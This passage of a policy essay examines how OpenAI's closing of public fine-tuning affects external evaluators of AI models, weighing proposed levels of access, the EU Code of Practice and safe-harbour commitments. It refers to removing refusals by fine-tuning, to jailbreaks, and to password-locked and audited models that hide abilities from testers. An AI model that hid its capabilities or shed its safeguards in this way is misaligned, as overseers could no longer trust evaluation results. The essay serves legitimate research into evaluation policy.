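Researchers can still regrade the old answers if the original teams kept them. A better judge, or a chemist, could determine how many of tuned GPT-3.5's harmful answers were useful, which the original scores don't measure. Anyone with the Llama-2 weights can also rerun that half of Qi and colleagues' study.

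More recent work will soon be in the same position. Nobody has explained why ordinary tuning made GPT-4o-mini safer but small open-weight models less safe. From 14 January, outsiders without a private arrangement will be unable to investigate this on OpenAI's own platform, and it is unclear how long Microsoft will keep such models tunable on Azure. The same limits apply to Betley and colleagues' work on emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, although other teams have reproduced that effect on open models.

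### OpenAI has given no safety reason

OpenAI's timetable for closing the service gives no reason, so it doesn't show that the company is acting because customers could use the service to remove refusals. In its email to customers, as quoted in the forum post *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, OpenAI says it is "winding down the fine-tuning API and platform" and sets out the dates. Users on the forum suggested that OpenAI wanted to save money or was short of computing power, but they were guessing.

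The software company Tessl covered the closure under a heading about frontier models reducing the need for fine-tuning. If OpenAI agrees, its view changed quickly, because in 2025 it was recommending fine-tuning to businesses as the tailored option. Better models could well have reduced businesses' need to train for a house style or an output format.

In June 2026 OpenAI also announced the end of three other developer products: a platform for running tests on models, a tool for building agents and a store of reusable prompts. This is consistent with routine product cuts. A safety motive is also possible, but there is no evidence of one so far.

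### What a developer can arrange instead

An evaluator who can't buy fine-tuning has to ask the developer for access. The simplest request is for a helpful-only model, with the developer's classifiers switched off for the evaluator's account.

According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have made some arrangements of this kind with the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The companies gave both bodies several versions of their safety classifiers, along with details such as known vulnerabilities and the scores the classifiers produced. The purpose was to find weaknesses in the safeguards, but the same access would also help evaluators measure what the model knows.

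A developer can also let an evaluator fine-tune under an agreement, as OpenAI did with Zhan and colleagues for GPT-4 in 2023. If the developer exempts a named evaluator from data screening, that evaluator can train the model on good solutions to hazardous tasks.

Evaluators can get deeper access without the weights leaving the developer. Bucknall and Trager's 2023 work on structured access and Casper and colleagues' paper on audits both describe interfaces that let an outsider run procedures on a model's internals without being able to copy them. Evaluators can also work at the developer's premises. A third option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that can hide the model from the evaluator and the test questions from the developer. Enclaves aren't yet practical for routine use with large models. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still need every party online at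 once, and that such tools must become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues sort these possibilities into three access levels. Each level combines access to the model, information about it, and time to test it, and includes what the level below provides.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
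| 1 | Prompts before release; helpful-only versions; the model's written reasoning; filters on or off | System prompt; topics left out of the training data; list of safeguards and how well they work | At least 20 business days |
| 2 | Unfiltered fine-tuning; control over sampling; probabilities of output tokens; filters' responses | Settings for tools and for running the model; detailed account of the developer's own test methods | At least 20 business days |
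| 3 | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning with the evaluator's own training formula; full access to filters | Breakdown of training data; full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

The first level includes helpful-only models. A company that met even this level would give evaluators most of what academics got by removing refusals from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The second level adds task-specific elicitation, which brought back most of the hidden ability in the password-locked models. An evaluator who suspects that a model complies but performs poorly needs the second level, because a helpful-only version might do just as badly.

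Token probabilities help evaluators measure how likely a model is to give a rare dangerous answer. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 500 times has about a 61 per cent chance of never seeing it (0.999^500). With token probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the likelihood of that answer directly, which saves a lot of sampling when time is short.

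Charnock and colleagues consider the second level "clearly within reach" for the leading companies, but their precedent for fine-tuning is weaker than that suggests. They cite the supervised fine-tuning service that OpenAI opened to the public in 2023, for which it screened the training data. The service shows that a company can run training for outsiders, but not that any company has been willing to let outsiders train a current model on any data they choose. The third level has no precedent on a closed model, and the evidence that it helps comes from models whose weights the researchers had.

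### What the EU Code asks for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they meet their duties under the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators. Appropriate can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but the Code doesn't specify which kinds of model access belong under each term. Charnock and colleagues wrote their levels to fill that gap, matching levels 1, 2 and 3 to the three terms in that order.

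That matching is their interpretation, and they say the Code allows others. A company could argue that the state of the art is whatever its competitors currently do. Under that interpretation, if no competitor lets evaluators fine-tune its models, the standard would require only testing with prompts. Meeting best practice also may not be enough to satisfy the Code.

The Code is firmer on helpful-only models. For monitoring after release, signatories are expected to give independent evaluators access to the model version with the fewest safety mitigations and to its written reasoning. Charnock and colleagues infer that the same access is appropriate for a full risk assessment before release, since the security risk and cost would be much the same. Other parts of the Code call for evaluations that minimise the risk of missing a capability and that test safeguards under attack. Charnock and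 colleagues take this as an argument for fine-tuning, but these parts don't explicitly give evaluators a right to it.

The Code is most specific about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given evaluators more than that. They report that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. External evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 also had one week.

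In a week, evaluators can run existing tests and try some jailbreaks, but they rarely have time to write demonstrations, train several copies, find out why one failed and try again. The training phase of Taylor and colleagues' auditing game took the equivalent of two people working for a week, and the investigators ran out of time before they got to the one ability Oak was hiding. Five days of fine-tuning access may therefore be less useful than its place in the table suggests.

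Longer tests also have a drawback for the evaluator, because developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release. A thorough test that begins four weeks before release may cover a version that nobody ends up using.

### The case for deeper access, and what it costs

Casper and colleagues argue that prompts alone can't support a rigorous audit, and Che and colleagues' tests of unlearned models support this. Charnock and colleagues add that deeper access can also show that a model is less dangerous than it first looked, because an evaluator with more time and information can rerun a surprising result. That benefits the developer too. Outside results are also more credible to governments and the public if the evaluator could check how the developer did its own tests.

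The most obvious risk is misuse. An evaluator with a helpful-only model could use it to plan a cyberattack. Fine-tuning also produces a dataset that removes a model's safeguards, and perhaps a record of which weaknesses in the filters were exploited, and a thief could use both. Access could also expose the company's secrets. Researchers have worked out details of a closed model's architecture from its token probabilities, and access to gradients makes this easier.

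Deeper access also takes staff time. Somebody at the company has to set up accounts, supervise the work and answer questions, often in the weeks before a release, and the people who know how to do this safely are likely to be busy.

Charnock and colleagues think that practices from other industries can deal with most of these problems. They mention accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything an evaluator does, confidentiality agreements, escorted visits and a single member of staff who coordinates the evaluation. These controls are cheap and sensible, and they should work well against theft of documents or weights, but they do less about what an evaluator learns. Someone who has read a correct answer about a pathogen still knows it after the evaluation ends, so choosing and vetting evaluators matters more than making their accounts expire.

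When OpenAI sold fine-tuning to anyone with an account, it was hard to argue that giving a vetted government institute the same access was too risky. That argument is easier to make now that models are more capable and the public can no longer tune them. Ending public access also weakens one reason for letting evaluators fine-tune. The AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes the AEF-1 standard for external evaluations, recommends giving evaluators fine-tuning access where users can fine-tune the model themselves. If no user can, a developer may reply that an evaluator doesn't need to test what a tuned copy would do.

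That reply is only partly right. Ending the fine-tuning service removes the danger of customers using it to train away refusals, but not the dangers from jailbreaks and stolen weights. The size of those dangers depends on the knowledge in the model, and fine-tuning is still one of the better ways to test for it.

### Invited and uninvited evaluators

Evaluators could use the commercial service without being invited, which none of the arrangements above allow. Qi and colleagues spent less than $0.20 fine-tuning on ten examples, measured the effect and published a result that was awkward for OpenAI. A developer that arranges access chooses who gets it, for which model and for how long. It may prefer evaluators it has worked with before, and evaluators who want to be invited again have a reason to be tactful.

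Confidentiality agreements protect dangerous details and trade secrets, but a broadly written one could also let a company delay or suppress a finding that embarrasses it. The agreement should state in advance what the evaluator may publish and when.

In exchange, an invited evaluator may get to test a new model before its release, without refusals or filters. As of December 2026, an uninvited OpenAI customer can at best tune a model from April 2025, with screened data. Invited access is clearly more useful for finding out what the strongest models can do, even after some allowance for lost independence. But it is a poor replacement when the goal is to check whether a company's account of its own models is honest, because the company controls the testing.

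Even uninvited researchers had to accept the provider's terms of use, which forbid many of the requests that a test of refusals has to include. The Canadian government team that tested GPT-4o-mini had to drop a category of questions after OpenAI flagged its account. A provider can also close an account, which may end a project halfway through.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to make a legal commitment not to sue people who test a system in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing vulnerabilities, and a technical commitment not to suspend their accounts for it. Because people misusing a system could also claim to be doing research, the researchers suggested that trusted universities or non-profits could help decide who qualifies.

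Such a promise would have helped the Canadian team, but it wouldn't have got a file of harmful examples past a data screen, and it can't reopen a service the company has closed. It also binds only the company that makes it, so a researcher who broke the law during a test could still face prosecution.

In the EU Code's measures on monitoring after release, signatories similarly commit not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing models or publishing the results. The evaluators must meet certain conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or endangering public safety. Signatories also commit not to train their models on the evaluators' tests without permission, which would help keep private test questions usable. But the companies choose these evaluators from applicants, using criteria they write themselves, and researchers they reject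 don't get these protections.
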